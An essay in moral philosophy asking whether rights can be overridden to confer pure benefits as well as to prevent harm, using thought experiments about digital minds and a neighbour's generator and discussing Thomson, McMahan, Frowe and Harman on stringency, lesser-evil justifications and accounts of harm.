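# Why preventing harm may justify infringing rights when conferring benefits does not

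## Overriding rights, and the question about benefits

In moral philosophy, overriding a right means permissibly acting against it because respecting it would be too bad for other people. Many philosophers who take rights seriously accept that one person's right can be overridden when that is the only way to spare others a much greater harm. It is less clear that a right may be overridden merely to confer a benefit, meaning a good for people who were not already suffering or in danger. Two invented cases illustrate the difference.

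Both cases involve digital minds, which run on computer hardware and have experiences that go well or badly for them. It is hard to say whether any such minds exist or how anyone could measure their welfare. The discussion from here on assumes that they exist and that the people in the cases know how each one is faring.

In *Relief*, the servers in a small building run several digital minds. A software fault has put the minds in pain, and the program that would clear it needs more electricity than the building can draw. A technician takes a generator from a neighbour's shed and uses it to run the program, which stops the pain. The neighbour is travelling, nobody can reach him, and he has not agreed to lend the generator.

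In *Top-up*, the building, the neighbour and the generator are the same, but the minds are contented and need no repair. More electricity would let them run in a richer environment, which would improve each mind's experience by exactly as much as the repair does in *Relief*. On a scale where zero is experience that is neither good nor bad, each mind goes from minus ten to zero in *Relief* and from ten to twenty in *Top-up*. In both cases, the technician takes the generator and the neighbour comes home to the same freezer of spoiled food.

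Taking the generator looks easier to defend in *Relief* than in *Top-up*, though anyone who simply adds up gains and losses should treat the two takings alike. If the generator stays in the shed in *Relief*, somebody goes on suffering, whereas in *Top-up* nobody is badly off either way. It also seems that the neighbour, had he been at home, ought to have lent the generator in *Relief* to end the pain, but could have kept it in *Top-up* without being mean. This second difference explains less than it seems to, because a duty to volunteer something does not by itself permit others to take it. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) remarks in *The Realm of Rights* that people ought to give blood, and that this hardly entitles anyone to extract it from those who refuse.

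### Claim rights and how they give way

The neighbour's right over his generator is a claim right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines through the matching duty. To say that the neighbour has a claim against the technician is just to say that the technician owes him a duty. This definition doesn't specify how strong the duty is. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat ordinary social aims such as greater national wealth, but rights that beat such aims can still differ in strength.

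An absolute right can never be overridden. The philosopher Alan Gewirth thought there was at least one, the right not to be made the victim of a homicidal project. But if it is permissible to kill one person to save a billion, as some of his critics think it might be, then even that right has a limit. A right with such a limit is usually said to have a threshold. It can be overridden when the gains exceed the threshold, but not by smaller gains, even if they outweigh the holder's loss. The right is therefore more than one more item to weigh against the gains.

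Thomson rejects the view that every claim is absolute, and she distinguishes infringing a claim from violating it. Someone *infringes* a claim by failing to give its holder what it is a claim to, and *violates* it only if he also ought not to have done so. The technician infringes the neighbour's right in both generator cases, and the dispute is over whether he violates it. How much good an infringement must do to be permissible depends on the right's *stringency*, or strength, which on Thomson's account grows with how bad the infringement would be for the holder.

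Thomson attaches other conditions too. A person who would have to infringe a claim should seek the holder's release beforehand if possible, and otherwise compensate the holder afterwards for any harm or loss. A large gain also does not excuse an infringement when the same gain was available without one. A technician who could have rented a generator nearby should not enter the neighbour's shed, however much pain the minds are in, so both cases need the stipulation that there was no other source of power.

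Some philosophers, known as specificationists, deny that rights can be overridden, because they think each right has its exceptions built in. The *Encyclopedia* illustrates a problem with this view using the example of a starving man who finds a pie cooling on a window sill. He may eat it, but afterwards he should apologise to the owner and pay for it if he can. If the owner's right had never covered the situation, it is hard to see why he should do either. Thomson's vocabulary explains why, since the man infringed a right that the owner still had. Adopting specificationism would also leave the puzzle about benefits unsolved, because we would still have to explain why the neighbour's right contains an exception for ending pain but none for increasing contentment.

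Thomson argues that people have no claim right to be saved, which counts against one solution to the puzzle. On that solution, the minds in pain have a right to the technician's help, so *Relief* sets one right against another, while *Top-up* involves only the neighbour's right, because nobody has a right to be made happier than contented. Suppose a surgeon can save a patient, Alfred, only by killing a healthy young man and transplanting his heart. Each stands to lose his life, so if Alfred had a claim to be saved, it would be as stringent as the young man's claim not to be killed, and the surgeon could fairly toss a coin between them. Since the surgeon plainly may not do this, Alfred has no such claim.

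The argument depends on its measure of stringency. Someone who thinks that claims to aid are inherently weaker, whatever the holder stands to lose, can reject the argument and still hold that people have a right to be saved. Thomson denies this right, but she thinks it would be monstrous to stand by with a life preserver while a child drowns, and sees no need to explain this by giving the child a claim. Likewise, the suffering of the digital minds could count heavily in the technician's favour even if they have no right to his help.

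### Consent, liability and the lesser evil

Jeff McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, distinguishes several ways to justify doing to someone what he would normally have a right against. The person may have consented. He may deserve the harm, as many people think culpable wrongdoers do. He may be liable to it, having lost his right against it because he is responsible for the fact that someone will be harmed. Or none of these may be true of him, but harming him may be the only way to prevent a substantially greater harm to others. Philosophers call this last kind a lesser-evil justification, and it is the only one that seriously raises the question about benefits.

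Consent can justify conferring benefits as well as preventing harm. If the neighbour had freely lent his generator to make contented minds happier, no one could object on his behalf. Liability does not extend to conferring benefits. McMahan ties it to situations in which some harm is unavoidable, so that harming the liable person always prevents harm to someone who is not liable. If the neighbour had knowingly planted the fault in *Relief*, he could be liable to lose his generator for as long as the repair took, but in *Top-up* there is no threatened harm for him to be responsible for. When the owner is innocent and unwilling, the technician needs a lesser-evil justification or something very like one. Even the term "lesser evil" fits *Top-up* badly, because leaving contented minds as they are is not obviously an evil.

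The standard example of a lesser-evil justification is the trolley case. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one person who cannot get out of the way. That person has not consented and is not responsible for the danger, but most people who discuss the case think the bystander may turn the trolley. Frances Kamm (2024) presents the broader problem as a challenge to nonconsequentialists, who deny that the goodness of outcomes settles what people may do, and in particular to those who accept a constraint against harming people who threaten no one. Her examples also include a flood or an unmanned missile that someone could redirect from a large city towards a country town, and choices in which people face significant injury but not death. In all of these cases the good achieved is that people are not hurt, so a judgment about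 the trolley does not yet tell us what to think about *Top-up*.

David Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, uses two examples to contrast liability with lesser-evil justification. In one, a man kills a villain because that is the only way to save the villain's innocent victim. In the other, a man rushing to catch an infant at the edge of a precipice knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. Both men act permissibly, but the villain has no complaint, whereas the rescuer has infringed the bystander's rights and owes him an apology or compensation. The two justifications also depend on different facts. If the villain were a surgeon on whom five other lives depended, he would be no less liable, but if the bystander were a surgeon and the bruises would keep him from operating, the rescuer's justification would be in doubt. A lesser-evil justification requires a broad comparison of outcomes,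 so it matters a great deal which outcomes may be included.

McMahan calls the limit on such justifications *wide proportionality*. The good that an act achieves must sufficiently outweigh the harm it does to people who are not liable to that harm, have not consented to it and do not deserve it. If it does, the act overrides any right it infringes and does not violate it, though the right-holder may still be owed compensation. Harm and infringement usually occur together in these cases, but either can occur without the other. The parents of a justly punished criminal may suffer terribly although no one has infringed their rights. Rodin imagines, conversely, a financial agent who infringes his client's right by trading against instructions, but makes the client richer. The neighbour would therefore have a complaint about the generator even if no food had spoiled and he had come home without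 noticing anything.

Philosophers disagree about whether a lesser-evil justification merely permits an act or also requires it. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, defend what they call the orthodox position, that people may usually act on such a justification or decline to. Helen Frowe, in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, holds that people are ordinarily required to act on it. The question about benefits comes first, because taking the generator in *Top-up* could be required only if it were permissible.

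### Two forms of the asymmetry

A *pure benefit* is a good that does not consist in removing or preventing a harm. The asymmetry is the claim that preventing harm can justify infringing a right where conferring an equally large pure benefit cannot. On the strong version, pure benefits never justify an infringement, however large they are. On the weak version, they can, but they count for less than preventing harms of the same size, so more benefit is needed to justify the same infringement.

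Let H be the harm that an act prevents, B the pure benefit it confers, and T the amount of good needed to override the right in question. This ignores how the good is distributed among people, which may matter a great deal. Without an asymmetry, the act is permissible when H + B ≥ T. The simplest version of the weak form multiplies B by some fraction k, making the test H + kB ≥ T. On the strong form, an act is impermissible if H is zero, however large B is.

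If k is one tenth, *Top-up* would have to produce ten times as much good as *Relief* to justify the same taking. Among human beings, that might protect most property from most schemes for making people happier. It would offer much less protection against a *super-beneficiary*, a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can. If the minds in the building were super-beneficiaries, a weekend's electricity might give them a thousand times the happiness that the neighbour could get from it, and a discount of nine tenths would do little to protect the neighbour's right. Someone who thinks that taking the generator would still be wrong must accept either the strong form, at least for rights like this one, or a version of the weak form on which the weight of benefits levels off before it reaches T.

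The strong form has an awkward consequence of its own. It forbids stepping on the corner of a stranger's lawn without permission, however much joy that would bring to however many contented people. Most people would probably allow the trespass. A defender can answer that the strong form holds only for rights above a certain stringency, but must then say where that threshold lies and why benefits begin to count below it.

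McMahan comes close to the weak form. Among the factors that affect how much harm is proportionate in the wide sense, he lists whether the good effect is preventing a harm or conferring a benefit. But his example does not isolate this factor. He says it might be proportionate to harm a person as a side effect of saving that same person from an only slightly greater harm, yet disproportionate to inflict the same harm on her as a means of giving somebody else a vastly greater benefit. The two acts differ in the kind of good, but also in who gains and in whether the harm is a side effect or a means. Either of those other differences could explain the verdict. *Relief* and *Top-up* keep both fixed, since the technician takes the same thing from the same man, in the same way, for the sake of the same third parties.

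The asymmetry concerns which goods can be weighed against infringing a right, not how far they must outweigh the harm. It is easily confused with the more familiar idea that harming people is worse than failing to help them. McMahan accepts a version of that idea, on which the constraint against harming is stronger than any constraint against allowing equivalent harm. This explains why the good achieved must exceed the harm done by a wide margin, and so why T is as high as it is. But it doesn't explain the asymmetry, because it concerns what the agent does, and the technician does the same thing in *Relief* and *Top-up*. If taking the generator is harder to justify than leaving the minds as they are, it is harder by the same amount in both cases.

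Another possible explanation has nothing to do with rights. Suppose the technician owns the generator and can run it in only one of two buildings, one with minds in pain and the other with contented minds. Neither choice infringes anyone's rights, yet it still seems that she should choose the minds in pain. If so, at least part of what makes *Relief* the easier case would remain even if the neighbour had no claim to his generator.

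## How much good it takes to override a right

The neighbour has a claim to his generator, so in both *Relief* and *Top-up* the technician must do enough good to override it, whatever else distinguishes the two cases. Thomson's account of how much good is enough starts with what she calls the Tradeoff Idea. In its final wording, infringing a claim is permissible if and only if it would be "sufficiently much better" for the people who gain from it than respecting the claim would be for the person who holds it. The principle compares the claim holder's loss with other people's gain, and the main difficulty is deciding what to count in each.

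### The claim holder's loss

Thomson first tries a version that compares the good of infringing a claim with the good of respecting it, no matter who receives either. She drops it because the result would be the same whoever held the claim. In the technician's case, the revised version requires the good of infringing the neighbour's claim to outweigh what the neighbour himself stands to lose.

No single surplus of good is enough for every claim. Thomson thinks one may kick a man in the shin, causing a mild pain and a bruise, if that would save four lives. But a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man for his organs to save five patients, although that would also leave four more people alive. The required surplus rises with the stringency of the claim, and so with the holder's loss. Thomson writes no formula, but the structure is easy to put into symbols. Let L be the claim holder's loss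 and G the gain to others. The infringement is permissible when

G − L ≥ s(L),

where s(L) is the required surplus, which grows as L grows. The threshold T, the amount of good needed to override the right, is then L + s(L). A larger loss therefore raises the threshold twice, once directly and once through the surplus.

L covers everything the infringement does to the claim holder, however trivial the act may sound. Thomson imagines a man with a disease that makes a kick in the shin fatal. His claim not to be kicked is therefore at least as stringent as his claim not to be killed. Similarly, if the generator powered a ventilator that kept the neighbour alive, his claim to the generator would be as hard to override as his claim to his life. The source of a claim doesn't affect its stringency, so a claim based on a promise is as stringent as one based on ownership if the holder stands to lose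 as much.

Other people's claims can change the comparison. Suppose the ventilator kept alive a lodger whom the neighbour barely knew. The neighbour's own claim would be about as weak as before, but taking the ventilator would be wrong because of the lodger's claim. When claims conflict, an infringement can also be permissible without any surplus of good. A driver whose brakes have failed, and who can only choose which of two people to hit, may toss a coin. Thomson therefore calls the Tradeoff Idea "grossly oversimple" as a general test of permissibility. She keeps the thought behind it to explain how much weight one claim has by itself, when nobody else's claim is at stake and there is no innocent way to achieve the same good. *Relief* and *Top-up* meet both conditions.

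### What counts as a gain

For Thomson, the gain is whatever is good for a person. She leaves what counts as good largely to intuition, but she means it objectively, so something can be good for people who never find out about it or who think it is bad for them. She also stipulates that missing out on a good counts as something bad happening to the person who misses it. Likewise, if somebody stops a piano from falling on a person's head, something good for that person happens. She compares this usage to what economists call opportunity cost.

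On this usage, *Relief* and *Top-up* get the same verdict. If the generator stays in the shed in *Top-up*, each contented mind misses ten units of good experience, which is bad for it in the same sense and to the same degree as ten units of unrelieved pain. There is no separate category of pure benefits that might count for less. The minds also have to gain the same amount in both cases, because in Thomson's final formulation the size of the required surplus depends "entirely" on how bad the infringement would be for the claim holder, and the neighbour loses the same food in both.

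Thomson makes this stipulation while discussing a different question. She wants a patient's need for a kidney to count equally whether a villain or an illness caused it, so she asks how good the kidney would be for the patient and ignores how wicked the villain was. She does not argue that benefiting someone who is already well off can justify as much as preventing an equal harm, so the stipulation should not be read as her considered verdict on cases like *Top-up*.

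Her principle allows benefits to count towards justifying an infringement, but none of her examples shows that a large benefit would be enough. In her chapter on tradeoffs, every gain that justifies an infringement is a rescue from death, blindness or the loss of one's legs. She thinks that "small satisfactions" spread over many people could not justify kicking someone, but this is because each of them is tiny. She does not suggest that satisfactions are the wrong kind of good.

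Thomson also counts uncertain gains. She thinks it can be permissible to kick someone if that would very probably save a life, even if the person in danger dies anyway. The kick is justified by an *advantage*, which is the increase in the probability of some good multiplied by how good it would be. A repair with a four-in-five chance of lifting a mind from minus ten to zero gives it an advantage of eight, and so does an upgrade with a four-in-five chance of lifting it from ten to twenty. Thomson admits that she knows of no good argument for or against counting probable gains this way.

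An example of Rodin's suggests that multiplying a harm by its probability may not work for grave harms. If a neighbour's faulty watering system is certain to do $100 of damage to a man's carpet, it seems he may do $100 of damage to the system to prevent it, but less if the chance of damage is only one in ten. Yet it seems permissible to kill someone to stop him playing Russian roulette with another person, even if only one of the gun's ten chambers is loaded. The example is about liability, so the gunman's guilt may explain why killing him seems permissible. If it doesn't, small risks of death count for more than their probability suggests, and it is hard to think of a benefit for which the same is true.

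### Adding gains across people

Many very small gains can add up to a large total. Under Thomson's High-Threshold Thesis, such a total cannot justify infringing a right. At least one person must gain enough to justify the infringement even if nobody else gained anything. Thomson says that "the numbers do not count" where claims are concerned.

Suppose overriding the neighbour's claim takes a gain of ten units. On the High-Threshold Thesis, a program that gives ten units to a single mind justifies the taking, but one that gives one unit to each of ten thousand minds does not, because no mind gains ten, even though the gains total ten thousand. In the formula, G becomes the largest individual gain instead of the sum.

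Since a surgeon may not kill one person to save one other, the thesis implies that he may not kill one to save a billion. Thomson calls a claim *maximally stringent* if no gain, however large, would make it permissible to infringe it, and she thinks the claims not to be blinded and not to have one's legs cut off are maximally stringent too. Less stringent claims can be permissibly infringed. One may cause somebody pain to save a single life, though not to save billions of people from a similar pain. The thesis also makes the trolley case harder to explain, since none of the five stands to gain more than the man on the side track would lose. Thomson suggests that the best solution is to count advantages, and not just actual gains, in determining what is permissible.

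Some people will feel that saving a billion lives must make a difference. Thomson suspects they are thinking that the victim ought to volunteer, but as with giving blood, that is a separate question from whether others may force the victim. She accepts the High-Threshold Thesis but rests none of her later arguments on it. Others, such as Rodin, think it clear that lesser-evil justifications involve adding up the harms to everyone affected. Thomson points out that people who reject the thesis still need some limit on this adding, because nobody thinks it permissible to kill one person to spare billions a minor headache.

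This dispute does not resolve the puzzle about benefits. Each mind gains ten units in both *Relief* and *Top-up*, so the two cases have the same largest gain and the same total. A ban on adding gains across minds protects the neighbour from a crowd of minds that would each become slightly happier, but not from a super-beneficiary, which would receive the whole gain itself. If one such mind would gain a thousand units from a weekend's electricity, the High-Threshold Thesis allows its gain to override any claim that is not maximally stringent.

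The neighbour's life would still be safe, because Thomson thinks it plain that no possible gain to one person could justify killing another. But the beneficiary in her example, Bloggs, is an ordinary man. Anyone who uses her judgment to rule out killing a person for the benefit of a being with a thousand times his capacity for well-being has to be confident that it doesn't depend on how little Bloggs can gain.

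### From permission to duty

The Tradeoff Idea says when one may infringe a claim. Thomson is explicit that it does not say when one ought to, and in *The Realm of Rights* she holds that the bystander may turn the trolley but need not. Frowe thinks that he must. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer restate her 2018 argument, with the first premise slightly reworded, roughly as follows:

1. People must minimise harm to others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights and without bearing an unreasonable cost.
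2. By turning the trolley, the bystander would minimise harm to others without violating anyone's rights.
3. The bystander can turn the trolley without bearing an unreasonable cost.

It follows that the bystander must turn the trolley. If he has a lesser-evil justification, turning it infringes the right of the man on the side track not to be killed, but does not violate it. That right therefore doesn't make the second premise false. Anyone who accepts the justification has already accepted most of that premise, and so is much closer than they may have realised to accepting that the bystander has a duty to turn the trolley.

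One way out is to deny that the bystander may turn the trolley. Lillehammer notes in *The Trolley Problem* that Thomson eventually came to this view. Another is to attack the third premise. Alec Walen and David Wasserman argue that turning the trolley would make the bystander a killer, and that this is an unreasonable burden to force on anyone. Whether or not that reply works for the trolley, it is weak in *Relief*, because having once taken a generator without asking is not much of a burden. If taking the generator is permissible and the first premise is true, the technician has a duty to take it.

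Frowe had defended a requirement of this kind in 2015, when she and Jonathan Quong disagreed in *The morality of defensive harm* about what claim rights demand of other people. Quong argued that a person's rights against harm depend on what she can reasonably demand of others. As Frowe understands him, a person has no claim against someone whose evidence indicates that the demand would be unreasonable. Frowe rejects this. She thinks a narrower account of what the right not to be harmed covers can deal with some of Quong's difficult cases, and that he cannot consistently explain what happens to a claim when there is a lesser-evil justification for harming its holder.

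Frowe also argues that a person may not defend herself against a harm that really is justified as the lesser evil, though she may if the other person has good evidence that he is justified but is mistaken. In *Relief*, if the neighbour came home early, he might have to stand aside while the technician wheeled his generator away. If the technician's monitor was faulty and the minds had never been in pain, the neighbour could bar the shed door. So on Frowe's view, when a lesser-evil justification overrides the neighbour's right, other people can acquire a duty to take his generator, and he can lose his permission to resist them.

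### Putting benefits in place of harm

Frowe's first premise mentions only harm, and if it is taken literally it settles *Top-up*. Using the generator would spoil the neighbour's food and prevent no harm. Leaving it alone would minimise harm, violate nobody's rights and require no sacrifice from the technician, so he would have to leave it alone, however happy it could make the minds. This is the strong form of the asymmetry, and it would apply even to harms that infringe no right. Someone who could easily cancel a free concert would have to do so if the music would depress one passer-by, even if it would delight thousands. Since the premise is meant for cases like the trolley, which involve only harms, it is fairer to read it as leaving benefits aside.

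A better test is to apply the premise to benefits, so that people must confer them on others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. Now suppose that there is no asymmetry, so that a large enough benefit makes it permissible to take the generator in *Top-up*. Taking it would then violate no right and would burden the technician very little, so he must take it, as must anyone else who walks past the shed and knows how to run a cable. If Frowe's view about self-defence carries over from preventing harm to conferring benefits, the neighbour may not stop them. People would then have a duty to infringe one another's rights to make people who are already contented happier.

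Few people would accept such a duty. If the asymmetry holds, the duty does not arise, because the benefit does not make it permissible to take the generator. But the mistake may instead be in the new premise, since many people doubt that anyone has a duty to make contented people happier. If they are right, the technician could be permitted to take the generator without having a duty to do so, and the argument would not support the asymmetry.

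We can separate these explanations by removing the neighbour from the case. Suppose the technician has a spare switch on his own wall, and pressing it would give the minds their richer environment without burdening anyone. If he knows this but can't be bothered to press it, his conduct is at least hard to defend, and some people would call it wrong. This suggests that the chance to benefit others can create a duty when nothing counts against doing so. If it can, then the reason he has no duty in *Top-up* must involve the neighbour's claim, as the asymmetry predicts.

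An opponent of the asymmetry can still answer that the benefit in *Top-up* is large enough to permit the taking but too small to require it. This answer works only if it takes more good to make an infringement a duty than to make it permissible. Frowe thinks it takes almost no more. People who agree with her about this therefore have more reason than others to accept the asymmetry or to deny that anyone must press the switch.

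### The gap between permission and duty

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer argue that the gap is wide. They start from Frowe's concession that the reasons for and against an infringement can balance exactly. When they do, the bystander may either turn the trolley or leave it alone, so the first premise needs amending. The amended premise is that people have a duty to minimise harm when the moral reasons for doing so *outweigh* the moral reasons against, and the burden on them is not unreasonable.

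The amendment makes little difference if ties are rare and easy to break. Suppose that saving five lives exactly balances the right of the man on the side track. If turning the trolley would also save a sixth person's leg, the good outweighs the right and the bystander must turn it.

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer accept the amended premise, but they deny that reasons must balance exactly whenever neither set outweighs the other. Someone choosing between two near-identical law firms will choose the one offering a slightly higher salary. But someone torn between a career in law and a career in philosophy may be just as torn after the law firm improves its offer a little, because the reasons for each career balance only *roughly*. They think the choice between saving lives and respecting a right is more like the choice of careers. On their view, the reasons to save five people roughly balance the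 reason not to kill one, and so do the reasons to save six. They leave open whether this is because the reasons are incommensurable, the comparison is indeterminate, or the options are, in Ruth Chang's phrase, "on a par".

They also offer a simple model in which, if saving N lives can make infringing a right permissible, saving more than M times N lives can make it a duty, where M is greater than one. They set M at five as an illustration. They think N is much higher than in the bystander's case when the only way to save the people on the track is to push a man in front of the trolley, because pushing him uses him as a means.

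| | Forbidden | Permitted but not required | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley (N = 3) | fewer than 3 lives saved | 3 to 15 | more than 15 |
| Pushing a man in front of it (N = 100) | fewer than 100 | 100 to 500 | more than 500 |

The numbers are only illustrations, and elsewhere in the article the optional range for turning the trolley runs up to eighteen. More importantly, the range widens as rights become more stringent. Its width is (M − 1) × N, or 12 lives for turning the trolley and 400 for pushing the man.

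The model differs from Thomson's account in two ways. It takes the number of lives into account, which the High-Threshold Thesis rules out. It also lets the manner of a killing affect the threshold, whereas Thomson makes stringency depend on how bad the infringement is for the victim, who dies either way. Neither difference affects the generator cases, because in both *Relief* and *Top-up* the technician takes the generator in the same way and the same number of minds gain.

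It is less clear how much the reply achieves. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer claim only that rough balancing is at least as plausible as Frowe's assumption of exact balance, for which they say she gives no argument. Rough balancing also suits people who already think the bystander has a choice, since it explains why he would have one whether he could save five, six or seven. However, it fits poorly with the model's sharp boundaries. If saving six people rather than five doesn't change the verdict, it is odd that saving three rather than two does. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer could say that the boundaries are blurred and the numbers are approximate. Gordon-Solmon develops and defends the idea further in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (2023).

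Peter A. Graham makes a more sweeping objection in *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023), a chapter in Lillehammer's edited volume. He argues that Frowe's first premise is false: people have no general duty to prevent harm whenever they can do so without violating rights or bearing an unreasonable cost. He also uses a separate argument from Kamm to defend the bystander's freedom not to turn the trolley. If Graham is right about harm, the corresponding premise about benefits is even less plausible, because a duty to make people happier is surely no stronger than a duty to prevent harm to them. We could then reject the absurd duty in *Top-up* without appealing to the asymmetry.

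Rough balancing helps an opponent of the asymmetry less than Graham's objection would. Suppose again that relieving ten units of suffering in a single mind is just enough to permit taking the generator, and keep M at five. Relieving more than fifty units would then make taking it a duty. If pure benefits count equally, the same figures apply in *Top-up*. If they count for a tenth as much, as on one weak form of the asymmetry, taking the generator becomes permissible at a hundred units and a duty above five hundred. A super-beneficiary that stands to gain a thousand units exceeds both thresholds. Anyone who thinks there can be no duty to take a neighbour's generator for a contented mind, however much it would gain, cannot rely on rough balancing, even with this weak form. They could instead adopt the strong form for rights of this kind, cap the weight of benefits, or join Graham in rejecting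 the premise that generates the duty.

### How much good, and what kind

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer mention another way to separate permission from duty, using Joshua Gert's distinction between requiring and justifying reasons. A requiring reason helps to make an act a duty, while a merely justifying reason can only help to make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. They suggest that our reasons to prevent harm may be strong enough to justify infringing a right but not strong enough to require it.

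The distinction between requiring and justifying force also clarifies the dispute over *Top-up*. A defender of the asymmetry can hold that the reason to make contented minds happier has requiring force, so the technician ought to press the spare switch, but that it has no justifying force against the neighbour's claim. An opponent can hold that the reason has enough justifying force to permit taking the generator but too little requiring force to make taking it a duty. Both positions are coherent, and people who hold them can agree about how stringent the neighbour's claim is.

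The defender and the opponent can also agree about the size of the threshold. If overriding the claim takes ten units of good, the defender will say that none of the good in *Top-up* counts, while the opponent will say that each mind supplies ten units. The asymmetry therefore needs a further premise about which goods count towards the threshold. Philosophers often settle this, perhaps without meaning to, by the word they choose for what is at stake. In the 3:16 AM interview *On Permissible Killing*, Walen makes an exception to the right not to be killed as a means where respecting rights would be "disastrous". If the same standard applied to property, *Top-up* could never qualify, because leaving contented minds as they are is not a disaster. If the word is "good", as it is for Thomson, *Top-up* qualifies when the benefit is large enough.

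## Where averting harm ends and giving a benefit begins

Anyone who thinks that only averting harm can justify taking the generator needs a way to tell when taking it would avert harm. *Relief* and *Top-up* seem easy to classify, because the minds are in pain in one case and contented in the other. A harder case is one in which the minds have enjoyed the richer environment for years on mains electricity, and the mains supply fails. Without the generator, each mind will drop from twenty to ten, which is still a contented level. Taking the generator would spare them a loss, but the choice is between the same two levels of well-being as in *Top-up*. Whether this case belongs with *Relief* or with *Top-up* depends on what harm is, which philosophers disagree about.

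### Three accounts of harm

On the *historical* account, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she was before. On the *counterfactual* account, it harms her if it is worse for her than what would have happened otherwise. McMahan (2014), in *Proportionality and Just Cause*, prefers "worse for her" to "makes her worse off", because "makes her worse off" implies a comparison between two states of a person, which would mean that death cannot be a harm.

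McMahan discusses an example of Kamm's in which the historical and counterfactual accounts disagree. Soldiers bomb a munitions store, which reduces nearby civilians' food supply but also scares off criminals who were about to kill them all. On the historical account, the bombing harms the civilians because they have less food than before, but on the counterfactual account it benefits them because they would otherwise be dead. McMahan thinks judgments of proportionality rely on the counterfactual sense, since judging proportionality involves comparing what will happen if someone acts with what will happen if nobody does. But he also thinks it acceptable to say that the bombing harms the civilians and is justified because it saves them from something worse.

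On the *noncomparative* account, to harm someone is to cause her to be in a bad condition, such as pain or injury, whatever her condition was before or would have been otherwise. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) defends this account with the case of a government that adopts a lax policy on radioactive waste. Generations later, some people are deformed or die young of cancer as a result. The policy also changes where people work and whom they meet, so none of the victims would have existed without it. It has not made them worse off than they were or would have been, but Harman thinks it plainly harms them. In her view, an action harms someone if it causes that person pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity.

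Harman allows that calling a condition bad may involve comparing it with something, and she suggests a healthy bodily state, which for her includes a normal human lifespan. Her account is therefore "noncomparative" only in that it does not compare the person's condition with that person's own past or with what would otherwise have happened to them.

Another case seems to favour the noncomparative account. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, McMahan describes a careless taxi driver who crashes on the way to the airport and breaks his passenger's arm. She misses her flight, and the plane crashes on take-off, killing everyone on board. The driver's carelessness was not worse for her, since it saved her life, but he still seems to owe her damages. The noncomparative account easily explains this, because a broken arm is a harm whatever else would have happened. McMahan instead explains it by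 arguing that liability depends partly on what people know and intend. If the driver had known about the plane and crashed because nothing else would keep her off it, he would have acted permissibly. The case therefore doesn't show that the counterfactual account is false.

### Three improvements of the same size

Somebody could make each of three people thirty points better off than they would otherwise be, on the scale used for the minds. Ruth has been in pain all her life, at minus thirty, and a treatment would bring her to zero. Sam lives happily beside a lake, at sixty, but its dam is about to fail, and he will drop to thirty unless somebody repairs it. Tara lives contentedly in a dry valley, at thirty, and would rise to sixty if somebody dammed the river and gave her a lake. The table shows which of these improvements count as preventing or removing a harm on each account.

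| Account of harm | Ruth: relief (−30 to 0) | Sam: loss prevented (60 instead of 30) | Tara: pure gain (30 to 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | No | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noncomparative | Yes | Only if the loss is itself a harm | No |

The historical account wrongly implies that treating Ruth prevents no harm, because leaving her untreated would not make her worse off than before. Yet she is the only one of the three who is suffering. If the minds in *Relief* had been in pain since they first ran, the account would also imply that ending their pain does not avert harm, which a defender of the asymmetry can hardly accept.

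The counterfactual account gives the same answer about all three people, because each of them will be thirty points worse off if nobody helps. Like Thomson's stipulation about missed goods, this leaves no pure benefits for the asymmetry to apply to. A defender could reply that withholding help is not an event, and so cannot harm anyone. On this view, the dam's failure would harm Sam, and whatever caused Ruth's condition harmed her, but nothing has harmed Tara. But if a landslide had diverted the river away from Tara's valley before she was born, she would be worse off than she would have been without it, and building the dam would undo a harm. It is hard to believe that a stranger's rights over his timber should depend on whether there was once a landslide.

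On the noncomparative account, Ruth's treatment removes a harm and Tara's lake is a pure benefit, as the asymmetry requires. Sam's case is less clear. Harman uses "harm" for causing bad states and "benefit" for causing good ones, and she sets aside the usage on which taking away a benefit is a harm. Sam would still be in a good state without his lake, so on her usage repairing the dam prevents no harm to him. On other noncomparative accounts, serious losses are also harms, so repairing the dam may prevent one.

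Harman's standard also means that the boundary between harm and benefit need not fall at zero on a scale of well-being. Suppose Tara is deaf and her thirty points would come from gaining her hearing. Harman counts deafness as worse than a healthy bodily state, so the treatment would remove a harm even though Tara's life is already good. If the same thirty points came from gaining perfect pitch, they would be a pure benefit. On this view, one must know what an improvement consists of before deciding whether it can justify infringing a right. Harman defines health by what is normal for the species, and it is unclear what standard would apply to a mind that belongs to no species.

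### Shiffrin against a single scale

Seana Shiffrin relied on a noncomparative account of harm in a 1999 article about "wrongful life" lawsuits, in which a child seeks damages for being born with a painful condition she could not have existed without. On the usual view, if her life is worth living overall, nobody has harmed her and she is owed nothing. Shiffrin thinks this view depends on treating harm and benefit as opposite ends of one scale, so that enough benefit cancels out a harm. *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a 2012 handout for a philosophy of law course on MIT OpenCourseWare, sets out two objections she makes to the single scale.

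One objection to the counterfactual account is that it cannot capture how seriously we take different failures. We often think failing to benefit someone is less serious than harming her or failing to save her from harm. On the counterfactual account all three are alike, since in each case the person ends up worse off than she might have been. The historical account does a little better, because it distinguishes draining Sam's lake from failing to make a lake for Tara. But it does not distinguish draining Sam's lake from failing to mend the dam, because he ends up below his starting point either way.

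Shiffrin also objects that, on a single scale, the same condition can be a harm to one person and a benefit to another. Someone who drops from 422 to 421 suffers a harm, while someone who rises from minus five to zero receives a benefit, although the first person remains far better off. If harm is only movement down the scale, it is hard to see why it should matter more than movement up. She asks why a loss should count for more than a missed gain when two people end up in identical positions, neither is more deserving, and neither had relevant expectations. Sam and Tara are two such people, since both will live at thirty without a lake if nobody works on either dam.

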